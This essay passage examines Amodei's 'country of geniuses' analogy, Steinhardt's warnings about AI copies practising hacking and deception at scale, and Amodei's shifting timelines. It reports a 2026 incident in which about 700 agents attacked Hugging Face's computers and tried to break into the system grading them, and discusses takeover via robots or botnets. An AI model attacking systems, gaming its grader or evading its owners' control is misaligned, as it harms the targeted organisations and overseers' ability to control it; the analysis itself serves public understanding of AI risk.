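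Steinhardt's 2023 security warnings depended more directly on his numbers. He expected copies to search many computer systems for weaknesses at the same time. They could tell whether an attack had worked, and they could practice on open-source code before attacking a real target. Manipulation worried him because copies can pool their experience. A million copies that each talk to someone for an hour gain 114 years of experience with people. They could practice deception on millions of people, whereas con artists become good at it after practicing on hundreds.

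In both of Steinhardt's cases, somebody misuses an obedient AI workforce. Kokotajlo's reply to the essay found it conspicuous that Steinhardt hadn't discussed whether the AI might act against people on its own. Amodei puts that possibility first, and picturing the AIs as a country makes it easy to raise, since a security adviser would naturally ask what a new country wants.

### How copies differ from citizens

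The comparison with a country is misleading in several ways. For example, Amodei admits that it is "not perfect" because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something quite alien.

Citizens disagree with each other, which limits what a government can make them do. A ruler who wants soldiers to fire on a crowd needs many people to obey, and some may refuse. Copies with the same weights would probably respond to the same order in the same way, so anyone who could persuade or trick one of them could do the same to millions. Amodei makes a related point about automated drones, which might follow illegal orders that trained people would be more likely to resist. In this respect a country of copies could be more dangerous than a country of people. But the copies wouldn't necessarily always act alike. Amodei notes that models show different personalities in different circumstances,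 and millions of copies would be working in many of them.

Copies also depend on somebody else's chips and electricity, whereas a country has its own land, food and army. Amodei responds to a similar objection, that the geniuses would have no bodies, by saying they could take control of self-driving cars and other robots, speed up the development of new ones, or pay people to act for them. All of these take time, though, and the owner of the datacenter could meanwhile switch the copies off. That protection works only if the owner notices the danger and wants to stop it, and an owner trying to seize power would not want to. Amodei worries that it isn't safe to leave such AI entirely to either companies or governments.

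One of Amodei's main policy proposals relies on this difference between copies and citizens. He wants democracies to slow authoritarian states by denying them advanced chips and the machines that make them, which could limit how many AI copies those states run but would not shrink their human populations.

The third problem is that the word "country" suggests a people with aims of its own. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that both utopian and dystopian accounts tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. Most of Amodei's security questions don't require AI to have its own aims, since mercenaries and tools of a dictator are dangerous without them. He also rejects the argument that training inevitably makes AI seek power. He thinks models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing, and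 that training is unpredictable enough for some of them to turn out destructive.

In a 2026 incident, AI copies jointly pursued something nobody had asked for. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", with some sacrificing themselves for the group, and they tried to break into the system that was grading them. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. This is good evidence that copies can coordinate around an unwanted goal, but the goal was much narrower than a national ambition, and the incident involved hundreds of copies rather than millions.

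Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet. That would weaken the owner's control, though most of these computers would have far too little memory to run a leading model.

There may also be more than one such country. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why China and America couldn't each have a country of geniuses. In his June essay, Amodei suggests that a nation three years behind in AI could be like a medieval army facing Marines from the Second World War, which implies that two such countries could still be very unevenly matched.

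### Amodei's dates and his later essays

In October 2024, Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In January 2026 he gave it a "decent chance" of arriving within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. Axios reported a stronger claim, that he firmly believed it would come within a year or two. In June he thought it likely if AI kept improving at the same rate for another year or two. His earliest date has therefore moved from 2026 to about mid-2027, while his confidence has grown. He told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two.

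In January the models still fell well short of the definition in at least one respect. Amodei cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability, whereas his definition calls for doing tasks that can take weeks.

His forecast for medicine has held steady. In 2024 he thought the compressed century might be complete in seven to twelve years on an aggressive timeline, or 2031 to 2036. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, which gives the same dates.

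Amodei has changed his emphasis on self-improvement. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he predicted that AI would probably help to build better AI, but that this would matter less than people might imagine, because the returns to intelligence diminish. In September 2026, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The two views are compatible if AI improves quickly but laboratories and clinical trials still limit what it can do for medicine. But by September he thought AI was improving fast enough to be dangerous.

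The later essays depend less on the original numbers. The June essay uses the country of geniuses to argue that AI will dominate military and economic power. It gives a round figure for the country's population but none for how fast each genius thinks. In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development: faster self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face. Copies still matter to his argument about the attack, but the danger he describes comes from how capable they are and how they behave as a group, and he doesn't give a figure for how many there would be.

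*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. Speed here means how quickly one generation of AI can produce the next, whereas in the 2024 definition it meant how quickly a copy could take in information and act.
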